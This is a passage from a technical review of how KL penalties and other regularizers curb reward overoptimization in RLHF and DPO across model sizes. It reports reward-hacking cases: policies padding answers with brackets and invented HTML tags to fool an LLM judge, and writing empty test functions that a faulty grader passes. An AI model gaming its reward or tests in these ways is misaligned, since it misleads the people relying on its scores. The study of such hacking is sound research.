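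The gain did not shrink as reward model size increased nearly 200-fold. But all of these reward models are small by current standards, and comparing final policies instead of the best checkpoints may overstate the ensembles' advantage. The PPO runs with the largest reward model lasted 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 because policies learned more slowly against it, and the ensemble's advantage at that size was clearer after the longer run.

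Ensembles were much less successful in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which tested a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarized Reddit posts. The policy's win rate was only 6.1% with a variance-penalized ensemble of three 410-million-parameter reward models, and 5.9% with three 1-billion-parameter models. The paper's own method, which suppresses policy updates where the reward model seems unreliable, reached 60.0% with a single 1-billion-parameter reward model. An ensemble can only detect errors where its members' scores differ, and models trained on the same data may share many of their errors.

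Held-out accuracy also predicts robustness poorly. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization. But Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on clean labels, and the one with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

### Whether a weaker penalty is a less valuable one

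Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, studied how the best KL coefficient, β, changes with the size of the reward model. They trained a 13-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 2, against reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, with values of β from 0.01 to 0.05. Both reward models were trained on the same set of about 61,000 comparisons.

As β fell, the policy trained against the 13-billion-parameter reward model lost much of its average score on 11 benchmarks, while the one trained against the 70-billion-parameter model lost little and did better at a lower β. Ivison and colleagues therefore lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the larger reward model.

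The larger reward model improved the final policy less than direct tests had suggested. When it picked the best of 16 responses, the average score rose 10.3 points over the starting model, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. After PPO, the policy trained with the larger reward model averaged 62.8 and the other 62.2, with most of the difference coming from a mathematics benchmark. More data did not reliably help. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons from six sources raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell to 61.6.

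Within the range tested in the KL sweep, weakening the penalty did less harm with the larger reward model, which supports the inference that the penalty is worth less with a better reward model. However, the weakest penalty tested was 0.01 rather than zero, so the sweep does not measure V for either reward model. Each run also lasted only one pass through the prompts, and the overoptimization curve shows why run length matters.

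Suppose the proxy reward rises linearly with d, with slope c, as Bai and colleagues found for much of training. The KL divergence is d², so the penalized reward is c · d − β · d², which is highest at d = c/(2β). To stop the policy at the peak of the gold reward, a developer should therefore set β to c/(2d), where d is the value at that peak. In the earlier example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3, so if c stays the same, the best β falls by a factor of 2.3.

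The value of the penalty depends on how long the unpenalized run would last, but the best β does not. At d = 12, the run with b = 0.3 has lost 0.04 from its peak. If it continues to d = 23, it will have lost 1.72, the same amount the run with b = 0.4 had lost at d = 12. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Reaching d = 23 would therefore take about twice as many steps as reaching d = 12. With that longer run, the penalty would be as valuable for the better reward model (b = 0.3) as for the other, although the better one needs less than half the coefficient.

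The penalty's value can even grow. On this curve, a run that goes twice as far as its peak loses 39% of the peak's height for any b. That loss is 0.69 units for b = 0.4 and 1.19 for b = 0.3, because the better reward model lifts the policy to a higher peak. If developers respond to better reward models by training proportionally longer, the penalty becomes more valuable in absolute terms while its best coefficient falls.

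So a lower best β is good evidence that the reward model has become more robust, but it is weak evidence about the penalty's value unless the length of training is also known. For runs of a fixed length, the evidence suggests that this value shrinks. Fixed-length comparisons may exaggerate the effect, however, because policies can learn more slowly against larger reward models, as Coste and colleagues found, and so end the run closer to their peak.

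Ivison and colleagues also trained their best policy for three passes through the prompts, using the 70-billion-parameter reward model. Its score peaked after half a pass on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and after one pass on mathematics. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, rose through all three passes. AlpacaEval 2 scores were also highest with the weakest penalty in the sweep (the lowest β), while mathematics scores fell there. Ivison and colleagues think AlpacaEval 2 differs because GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the AlpacaEval judgments. A developer who measured quality only with AlpacaEval 2 would conclude that the penalty had no value, even though it was protecting the model's mathematical ability.

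## Larger policies trained against imperfect rewards

A better reward model lets the policy move further from its starting point before true quality falls. A larger policy starts out better but may also be better at finding the reward model's errors. Enlarging the policy while keeping the reward model fixed shows which effect is larger.

### Two policies against one reward model

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, without a KL penalty. The larger policy had a higher gold reward from the start and gained less from training. However, the gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy's errors, was also almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

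These results count against two of the premises about scale. If larger policies needed to move less, the gold reward of the 6-billion-parameter policy should have peaked earlier. If larger policies found more errors, its gap should have been wider. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may simply be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from. In the Bayesian reading of RLHF, a more accurate model improves the prior and leaves the evidence unchanged.

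The larger policy reached a lower KL divergence in the same number of training steps. In runs with equal steps, it would therefore overshoot its peak slightly less, and a penalty that acts like early stopping would help slightly less.

The evidence that the KL penalty acts like early stopping comes from a separate sweep, in which the policy and the reward model both had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL divergence, the penalized policies had a higher proxy reward but no more gold reward, so the penalty made the proxy a less reliable measure of quality. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slowed the growth of KL, and appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain this difference.

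Gao and colleagues did not train the 6-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty, so their experiments do not show how V changes with policy size. They also warn that two policy sizes may be too few to reveal a trend.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) tested much larger policies, with 9 to 200 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and science questions. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from training fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The gain also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the decline is not only due to the reward model being smaller than the policy.

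Hou and colleagues kept a KL penalty in every run, so a smaller gain from training does not show that the regularizer is less valuable. Without the penalty, the 200-billion-parameter policy might have gained almost as much, which would put V close to zero, or collapsed completely, which would make V very large.

### Rare responses with very large errors

How well a KL penalty protects a policy of any size depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

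var(gold) / (var(gold) + var(noise))

points of gold reward, where var is the variance. If the gold reward and the noise vary equally, the policy gets half a point. It gains less than the proxy suggests, but its gold reward never falls. The falls in real experiments must therefore come from another kind of error, such as a preference for length that stops matching quality, or from noise with more extreme values.

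Extreme values matter because the reward sits inside an exponential in the solution to the penalized objective. Suppose the reference model gives a flawed response with probability p, and the reward model overrates that response by t points. The solution multiplies p by exp(t/β), so the flawed response starts to dominate once

t > β · log(1/p)

The right-hand side grows slowly as responses become rarer. At β = 1, it is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million response and 27.6 for a one-in-a-trillion response. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error is about 5 points among a million responses and about 7 among a trillion, so the penalty exceeds the largest error in both cases.

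Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², the largest error is about 1,000 points among a million responses and about 1 million points among a trillion. No value of β is high enough to offset errors that grow this fast.

Limiting the KL divergence directly does not help either. Moving 1% of the policy's probability onto a one-in-a-million response raises the KL divergence by only about 0.08 nats, and if the proxy overrates that response by 1,000 points, the average proxy reward rises by 10 points. Moving 0.01% onto a one-in-a-trillion response raises the divergence by about 0.002 nats, and an error of 1,000,000 points adds 100 points to the average. In both cases the policy behaves like the reference model at least 99% of the time, so true quality barely changes while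 the proxy reward rises.

In this calculation, a larger policy changes only p. If it gives the flawed response a thousandth as often, the error has to be 6.9β points larger to have the same effect. This helps against errors of a few points but hardly at all against errors of hundreds of points. Whether the reward has an upper limit matters more than the policy's size, because a reward with a limit, such as pass or fail on a test, cannot have heavy-tailed errors.

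### A tuned KL penalty at three policy sizes

In Ackermann and colleagues' instruction-following experiments on the AlpacaFarm dataset, a tuned KL penalty added 4.1 points to the win rate at 0.5 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 3 billion. Training without any regularizer also helped larger policies more, adding nothing to the win rate of the smallest policy, 1.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters, and 17.9 points at 3 billion. Hou and colleagues found the opposite, with larger policies gaining less.

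The reward models probably explain much of this difference. Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed, while Ackermann and colleagues built each reward model from the supervised fine-tuned model of the same size as the policy, so their largest policy also had the largest reward model. They also trained the 3-billion-parameter reward model on about 43,000 preference comparisons and the two smaller ones on about 86,000, because the smaller dataset did not make those two accurate enough to train a policy. The growth from 4.1 to 8.6 points therefore cannot be attributed to the policy alone.

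Chance may also account for part of the trend. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the entire 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline twice more, from supervised fine-tuning to the search for the best coefficient. With a KL penalty, the three policies reached win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, a spread of 13.4 points, which is larger than the penalty's gain at any size. This spread doesn't directly measure the uncertainty in V, since a better reward model would also raise the unregularized score, but it suggests that a trend based on one run at each of three model sizes is weak evidence.

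The search for the best KL coefficient is unlikely to have created the trend. Ackermann and colleagues tried five coefficients at each of the smaller sizes and only two at 3 billion parameters. A shorter search tends to understate the gain, yet the 3-billion-parameter policy had the largest gain. The number of training steps doesn't follow the trend, because the middle-sized policy trained for the most steps.

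### One judge for two policies

In a second set of experiments, Ackermann and colleagues held the reward fixed and trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In one version, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, a rule compared the policy's answer with the correct one. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

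| Policy size | Reward | Before training | No regularizer | KL penalty | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | +3.5 points |
| 1.5 billion | Judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | +53.6 points |
| 0.5 billion | Rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | −7.9 points |
| 1.5 billion | Rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | −0.5 points |

When the judge supplied the reward, the penalty helped the larger policy about 15 times as much as the smaller one. Without the penalty, the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved almost nothing. In the corresponding run with the smaller policy, responses filled with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. These results are the clearest evidence in these experiments that a more capable policy can exploit a fixed reward more severely.

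Most of the 53.6 points, however, come from the fall in accuracy during the unregularized run. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the problems before training, so skipping training would have avoided 35.6 points of the damage. Compared with the best checkpoint of the unregularized run, the penalty can have added at most 18 points. The smaller policy was also exploiting the judge by the end, but it started at 3.0%, so its accuracy could not fall far. The larger policy's result comes from a single run, while the smaller policy's results are averages over three random seeds.

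With the rule, the penalty did harm at both sizes, but less at the larger one. The smaller policy had to change much more, from solving 3% of problems to about half, so a penalty on change may have blocked more of its improvement. This fits the premise that larger policies need to change less. A fixed penalty can therefore look better at larger sizes simply because it does less harm there.

Ackermann and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 in all these runs and did not tune it. The losses with the rule therefore show the effect of carrying over a setting from another task, and are not negative values of V. With the judge, a tuned penalty might have added more than the table shows at either size.

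### Penalizing steep rewards instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues also tested an alternative to the KL penalty, gradient regularization. The gradient is the list of slopes that tell the training algorithm how the average reward would change if it adjusted each of the policy's weights. Gradient regularization subtracts a charge for steep slopes:

E[r(y)] − (γ/2) · ‖g‖²

g is the gradient of the average reward, ‖g‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and γ sets the regularization strength. The training code computes the gradient, makes a tiny trial change to the weights, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows which weight changes would reduce ‖g‖².

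Flat regions of the reward, where small changes to a response hardly alter its score, are preferable because steep regions often reflect errors in the reward. Two nearly identical responses should have similar true quality, so a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy that settles on a narrow spike in the reward has probably found such an error.

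Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose that two sufficiently similar responses can differ by at most s points in true reward. Let P be the share of response pairs drawn from the policy that are this similar and yet differ by more than K points in the proxy reward, where K is larger than s. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

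2 · (σ(K) − σ(s))² · P

For example, if s is 0.5 and K is 4, the two probabilities are 62% and 98%, and the excess loss is at least 0.26 · P. Flatter regions have a smaller P, which lowers this minimum. The proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, but text is discrete, so the evidence for using the method with language models is mainly experimental.

In those experiments, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty at every size. On AlpacaFarm, it added 5.7 points over no regularizer at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.5 at 1.5 billion and 15.0 at 3 billion. Its benefit grew faster with size than the KL penalty's, although the reward models grew too. With the GSM8K judge, it reached 41.0% and 67.8%, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty.

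The main advantage of gradient regularization over a KL penalty is that it does not penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model. A KL penalty does, even when the move improves the responses. In the GSM8K runs with the rule, the KL penalty lowered accuracy at both sizes, while gradient regularization raised it by 4.1 points for the smaller policy and 2.8 for the larger. The rule also favored formatting, which could earn up to 3 points of reward, over a correct answer, which could earn only 2. Unregularized policies concentrated on formatting, while policies trained with gradient regularization earned slightly less formatting reward but gave more correct answers.

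In the three repetitions at 1.5 billion parameters, gradient regularization also had its clearest lead with the weaker reward models. With the strongest reward model, reference resets did slightly better, at 42.4% to 40.2%. Gradient regularization could still encourage reward hacking in a region where the reward is flat but wrong, though Ackermann and colleagues did not come across one.

Reference resets seem to work partly through the same mechanism. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses as the gradient shrank towards the end of each round. Ackermann and colleagues also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed penalty at β = 0.06. The two methods should have the same solution after five rounds. The policies reached similar proxy rewards at that point, but the one trained with resets had a much higher gold reward.

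The extra benefit of resets was smaller for larger policies. The table shows how often the gold reward model preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries.

| Policy | Fixed KL penalty | With resets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 points |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 points |
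| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 points |

These differences compare two ways of regularizing, so they are not values of V. The reward models again grew with the policies, and resets have less to correct when the reward model is more accurate. The summarization reward models also learned from about 278,000 comparisons, several times as many as on AlpacaFarm, where the value of the KL penalty grew. The benefit of regularizing could shrink with policy size when data is plentiful and grow when it is scarce, but nobody has tested this by varying policy size and data together in this set-up.

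### Stopping the hacking without stopping the learning

A KL penalty can eliminate reward hacking and still not be worth using. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on programming problems with a deliberately faulty grader. The grader gave full marks to any response that defined its own test function, if the function ran without an error, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution.

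The policy exploited the grader in 49.8% of its responses without a KL penalty and in none with a penalty coefficient of 0.05. But the penalty also removed most of the accuracy gain from training. Averaged over four system prompts, accuracy was 39.5% before training, 44.0% after training without the penalty and 40.3% after training with it. Zhao and colleagues report only this coefficient, and a weaker penalty might have kept more of the gain.

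*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses the theoretical solution to show why hacking and learning are hard to separate under a pass-or-fail reward. All accepted responses to a problem have the same reward, so the solution multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If a fifth of the reference model's accepted responses to a problem are hacks, a fifth of the trained policy's will be too. Changing the penalty's strength, β, changes how often the policy gives an accepted response, but not the share of accepted responses that are hacks.

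Across different problems, though, the choice of β does matter. Suppose the reward for an accepted response is 1 and the reference model exploits the grader 0.01% of the time on every problem. It solves an easy problem 40% of the time and a hard one only 0.0001% of the time. The penalized solution then gives these probabilities:

| β | Correct solution to the easy problem | Exploit on the hard problem |
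|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99% |

At β = 0.2 the policy has learned nearly everything it can about the easy problem and rarely exploits the hard one. Such a setting exists only because the reference model produces the exploit much less often than a correct solution to the easy problem. If it used the exploit more often, the useful range of β would narrow and eventually disappear.

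Zhao and colleagues' results resemble the bottom row. They counted a response as a hack only if its real solution was wrong. Under the system prompt used in training, the unpenalized policy solved 45.4% of the problems and hacked 49.8%, together about 95% of its responses. It seems to have kept solving the problems it could solve and exploited the grader on nearly all the others, so the hacking replaced failures and did not lower accuracy.

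The value of the penalty then depends on whether a hack is worse than an ordinary failure. The penalty lowered this policy's accuracy by 4.7 points under the training prompt, so its value is negative if Q measures only accuracy, but it could be very valuable if Q also counts the harm of a program that falsely appears to pass its tests. Larger policies solve more problems without exploits, which leaves fewer problems where an exploit is the only way to earn the reward, but they may also be more likely to find the exploit.

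Real training does not follow the theoretical solution exactly. Li and colleagues trained a very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits under a grader that accepted one wrong answer to each problem. At the start, 12.8% of accepted responses were wrong. When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one of the 64 problems, training without a KL penalty reduced this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all of them, the share ended at 16.0% on average and rose to more than 70% at a higher learning rate.

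The difference arises because all the problems share the same weights. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, and each rejection by the grader makes it less likely. The grader never rejects an exploit that works on every problem, so the exploit's likelihood isn't reduced in this way. The self-written test function in the programming experiment is such an exploit, so training may have spread it more than the solution predicts.

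Where a developer applies the penalty can matter as much as its strength. Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring the KL divergence only on responses written without a system prompt, while the rewards came from responses written with one. With the same weight of 0.05, hacking fell to at most 0.2% and average accuracy was 44.2%, about the same as without a penalty. Accuracy varies by several points between runs, but the difference in hacking is far too large to be noise. The experiment used one policy size, so it does not show whether this advantage would hold for a larger one.

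### More training on the same model

Longer training can change a regularizer's value even when the policy stays the same size. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a rule-based reward. They grouped the problems by how often the model solved problems of that type and level before training. In the group with initial accuracy between 20% and 40%, gradient regularization led unregularized training by 0.8 points after 250 steps and 4.2 points after 1,000. Between those steps, the unregularized policy's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 37.6%, while the regularized policy's continued to improve.

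Longer training does not always cause a decline. Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts with a KL penalty. The reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then levelled off, so the later part of the run mostly wasted computing power.

The quality of the reward largely determines whether more optimization helps or hurts. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards from running a program against tests with rewards based on the policy's own confidence. One confidence reward, for example, is higher when the policy's next-token probabilities have lower entropy, meaning they are concentrated on fewer options. Such rewards don't require known correct answers, but a policy can raise them by becoming more confident even if its answers don't improve.

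Jin and colleagues kept the policy at 1.5 billion parameters and increased the number of passes over each batch of responses from one to three. With a changed clipping setting and rewards from tests, final accuracy on a programming benchmark rose from 15.4% to 17.7%. With the entropy reward, accuracy fell from 13.9% to 8.3%.

A KL penalty delayed the damage from confidence rewards but did not prevent it. In the main unpenalized runs, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer within 100 steps, as the policies stopped producing the long reasoning the problems required. One of these policies peaked at 15.2% accuracy and fell to 9.3% by step 200. A version trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.005) peaked at 15.0% and was at 13.0% at step 80. Part of the gap between 9.3% and 13.0% comes from the shorter run. For the other three confidence rewards, the penalty changed final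 accuracy by −1.2 to +0.8 points.

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The penalty again slowed the loss of variety in the responses but did not substantially improve final accuracy. They tried only β = 0 and β = 0.005 at each size, so a stronger penalty might have done more.

These runs also do not isolate the effect of size, because the smaller policy was a general reasoning model and the larger one a specialized programming model, and a confidence reward changes whenever the policy does. A 4-billion-parameter model from a third family reached 41.5% with one of the confidence rewards and no KL penalty, compared with 34.6% with rewards from tests. It kept this lead until the run ended at step 105, while the 7-billion-parameter model deteriorated much as the smallest one had.

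## The reference model's hold in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so enlarging a DPO model enlarges the policy and its implicit reward model together. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a separate reward model, a larger reward model reduced overoptimization, while a larger policy had little effect on when it began. Larger DPO models should therefore overoptimize less, and they did in the main test of this, which used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. But β constrains the policy more loosely in DPO than in reinforcement learning, and the same β can lead to very different KL divergences at different model sizes.

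### A loss on fixed pairs

In reinforcement learning, the training code applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy has just written, so a policy that drifts towards strange text pays for it immediately. DPO never samples from the policy. The reference model enters the loss only through the margin

m = log( π(w)/ref(w) ) − log( π(l)/ref(l) )

which measures how far training has raised the odds of the preferred response w over the rejected response l. The loss is −log σ(βm), and the probabilities of all other responses are missing from it.

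*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three possible responses. The reference model gives a and b 45% each and gives c, the worst response, 10%. The only comparison in the data prefers a to b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the probability of b is zero, however the policy divides the rest between a and c. For any β, the policies with this minimal loss range from a KL divergence of 0.6 nats from the reference model, where a and c keep their original proportions, to 2.3 nats, where the policy nearly always answers c.

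Rafailov and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. After training on a single comparison, the network gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, and the probabilities of the two compared sequences often fell. This happened with DPO and two related losses, at β values from 0.01 to 0.5.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues add a supervised loss that rewards the policy for imitating the preferred responses. In the example, this moves all the probability to a. They point out that β only scales how strongly each comparison changes the policy, whereas the added loss alters the direction of the change. They tested the method on models of about 7 billion parameters, so its benefit at other sizes is unknown.

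### Where the push stops

Most preference datasets label each pair once, so the DPO loss, like a reward model's, keeps falling as the margin m grows, whatever the value of β. The gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude β · σ(−βm), which shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. The losses used in sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) and identity preference optimization (IPO) reach their minimum at a finite margin.

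| Method | Loss for one pair | Margin at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) | Never |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | 1/β |
| IPO | (m − 1/(2β))² | 1/(2β), with a pull back beyond it |

At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 150. At β = 0.01, the target is 50, so a finite target can still allow a very large change.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes Azar and colleagues' theoretical reason for proposing IPO. The reward implicit in DPO is the log-odds of a preference, which goes to infinity as the preference approaches certainty, and no finite KL penalty can offset an infinite reward. IPO instead maximizes the probability of being preferred. That probability cannot exceed 1, so IPO's ideal solution never changes the odds between two responses by more than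 a factor of exp(1/β).

IPO does not solve the problem in the three-response example. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio between the two compared responses near the reference model's ratio but does not keep the policy near the reference model, so response c could still take any share of the probability. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), IPO's uniform target also pushes too hard on pairs where the true difference is small and too weakly on pairs where it is large. And if the reference model favours the rejected response by 8 nats, a margin of 5 leaves the policy still favouring it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives the general condition.

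Before training, the margin is zero and the push is β/2, so halving β also halves the first updates. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. At β = 0.0005 the policy barely moved. The KL divergence peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. A developer who lowered β to give the policy more freedom could therefore have made it move less. Most developers use adaptive optimizers, which rescale the updates and hide much of this effect, except at very small β. Dividing the loss by β removes the effect without changing the optimum.

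### Three losses at three model sizes

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one pass over 92,000 comparisons with each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. For each of the 63 combinations, GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

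With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models, had lower win rates, and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less. With IPO, its KL divergence was also much more tightly controlled, and it showed little or no overoptimization.

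The decline began early. Most runs with a low β, and so a wide KL budget, had their best win rate at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through the data. At 128 comparisons per update, that is about 180 updates, only 30 after the learning rate finished warming up. The true peak may have come even earlier.

Gao and colleagues' curve, d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results do not favor Gao and colleagues' formula over that quadratic. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the broad rise and fall is more reliable than the exact position of any peak.

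Smaller models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted the log-ratio between its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and it explained more at every size when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest pattern in the preferences first. If so, a higher β reduces the total change but concentrates what remains on a misleading cue. A separate length penalty did not eliminate overoptimization in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it lowered the win rate at small KL budgets.

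The reliance on length may help explain why the smallest model moved so far from the reference model. A model that cannot distinguish good summaries from bad ones by their content has to separate the pairs using coarse features such as length, and changing a coarse feature alters nearly every response. Rafailov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The Pythia experiments used the same learning rate at every model size, which could have influenced the comparison. More recent experiments on Qwen3 models suggest that the best learning rate for DPO is lower for large models than for small ones. If that also holds for Pythia, the shared rate was relatively high for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, yet that model still overoptimized the least.

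### Equal β and the missing baseline

The Pythia results are good evidence that overoptimization at a given β shrinks with model size, at least up to 6.9 billion parameters. They do not show whether V, the gain from the best-tuned regularizer, shrinks too.

Measuring V requires a run at zero strength, which standard DPO can't provide because its loss at β = 0 is log 2 for every policy, so the model learns nothing. Kruzhilov's rescaled loss becomes −m/2 as β approaches zero, which pushes every pair apart with constant force. The reference model's probabilities only add a constant to this loss, so they no longer affect training. This is the natural unregularized version of DPO, and comparing it with the best β at several model sizes would measure V. Kruzhilov found it less stable than any run with a positive β, but he tested only models of about 3 or 4 billion parameters.

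Without that baseline, the best substitute is to measure the harm from setting β too low. Rafailov and colleagues' results suggest that this harm shrinks with model size, since the larger models degraded less at wide KL budgets. The larger implicit reward model could explain all of the improvement, because a DPO experiment cannot enlarge the policy without enlarging the reward model too. Stopping every run after a quarter of the data would also have avoided much of the damage at all three sizes.

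### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance for this problem. A reward learned from comparisons is accurate, on average, for the kinds of responses that the comparisons cover. If those responses come from the reference model, the coverage of a new policy depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

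C = Σ π(y) · π(y)/ref(y)

C is 1 when the policy equals the reference model and rises as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. Huang and colleagues prove that the reward's average error on the policy's responses is at most about √C times its error on the reference model's responses.

KL divergence can stay small while C becomes large, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the policy starts out identical to the reference model, then moves 1% of its probability onto a response that the reference model produces one time in a million. This increases the KL divergence by only about 0.08 nats but raises C from 1 to about 101, so the reward's average error could be ten times as large. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence limits this error directly, because that divergence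 equals (C − 1)/2.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, combines the two penalties. In the DPO loss, it replaces each log(π/ref) with

π/ref + log(π/ref)

and clips extreme values. For rewards between 0 and R, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). With the chi-squared term added, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

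The new penalty is stronger at the same β, so a fair comparison has to tune β separately for each method. Huang and colleagues do this in an example with four responses. The figures below use that example and add a dataset of 1,000 comparisons. The reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one excellent (worth 1) and one worthless, each appear once in 2,000 tries. The rest of the time, the model gives a common response that is also worthless. About one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, and the learned reward may then swap their values. When it does, the ideal KL-penalized policy gives the decent response at most 94% of the time, whatever the β. Adding the chi-squared term raises this maximum to 99.4%. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the chi-squared term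 is added. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which DPO does badly at every β.

Huang and colleagues' main theorem bounds the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy. The bound grows with the coverage C of that policy alone, whereas the guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Liu and colleagues add a supervised loss to DPO, but according to Huang and colleagues, this gives a similar guarantee only under a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy.

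The experiments are much narrower than the theory. Huang and colleagues trained one model, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, on the Reddit summaries with three random seeds, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
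| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the methods perform too similarly to tell apart. DPO also peaked at around half a pass, so stopping it there might have removed even that small difference. The chi-squared term mainly protects against setting β too low or training too long, which is only weak evidence that it would produce a better policy when each method is tuned as well as possible.

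The DPO column also shows that lowering β from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced the small model's performance by 41 points after one pass. The same table for a 7- or 70-billion-parameter model would show whether larger models still need the protection. Rafailov and colleagues' results suggest that the chi-squared term would have less damage to prevent in those models.

### Choosing β for a larger model

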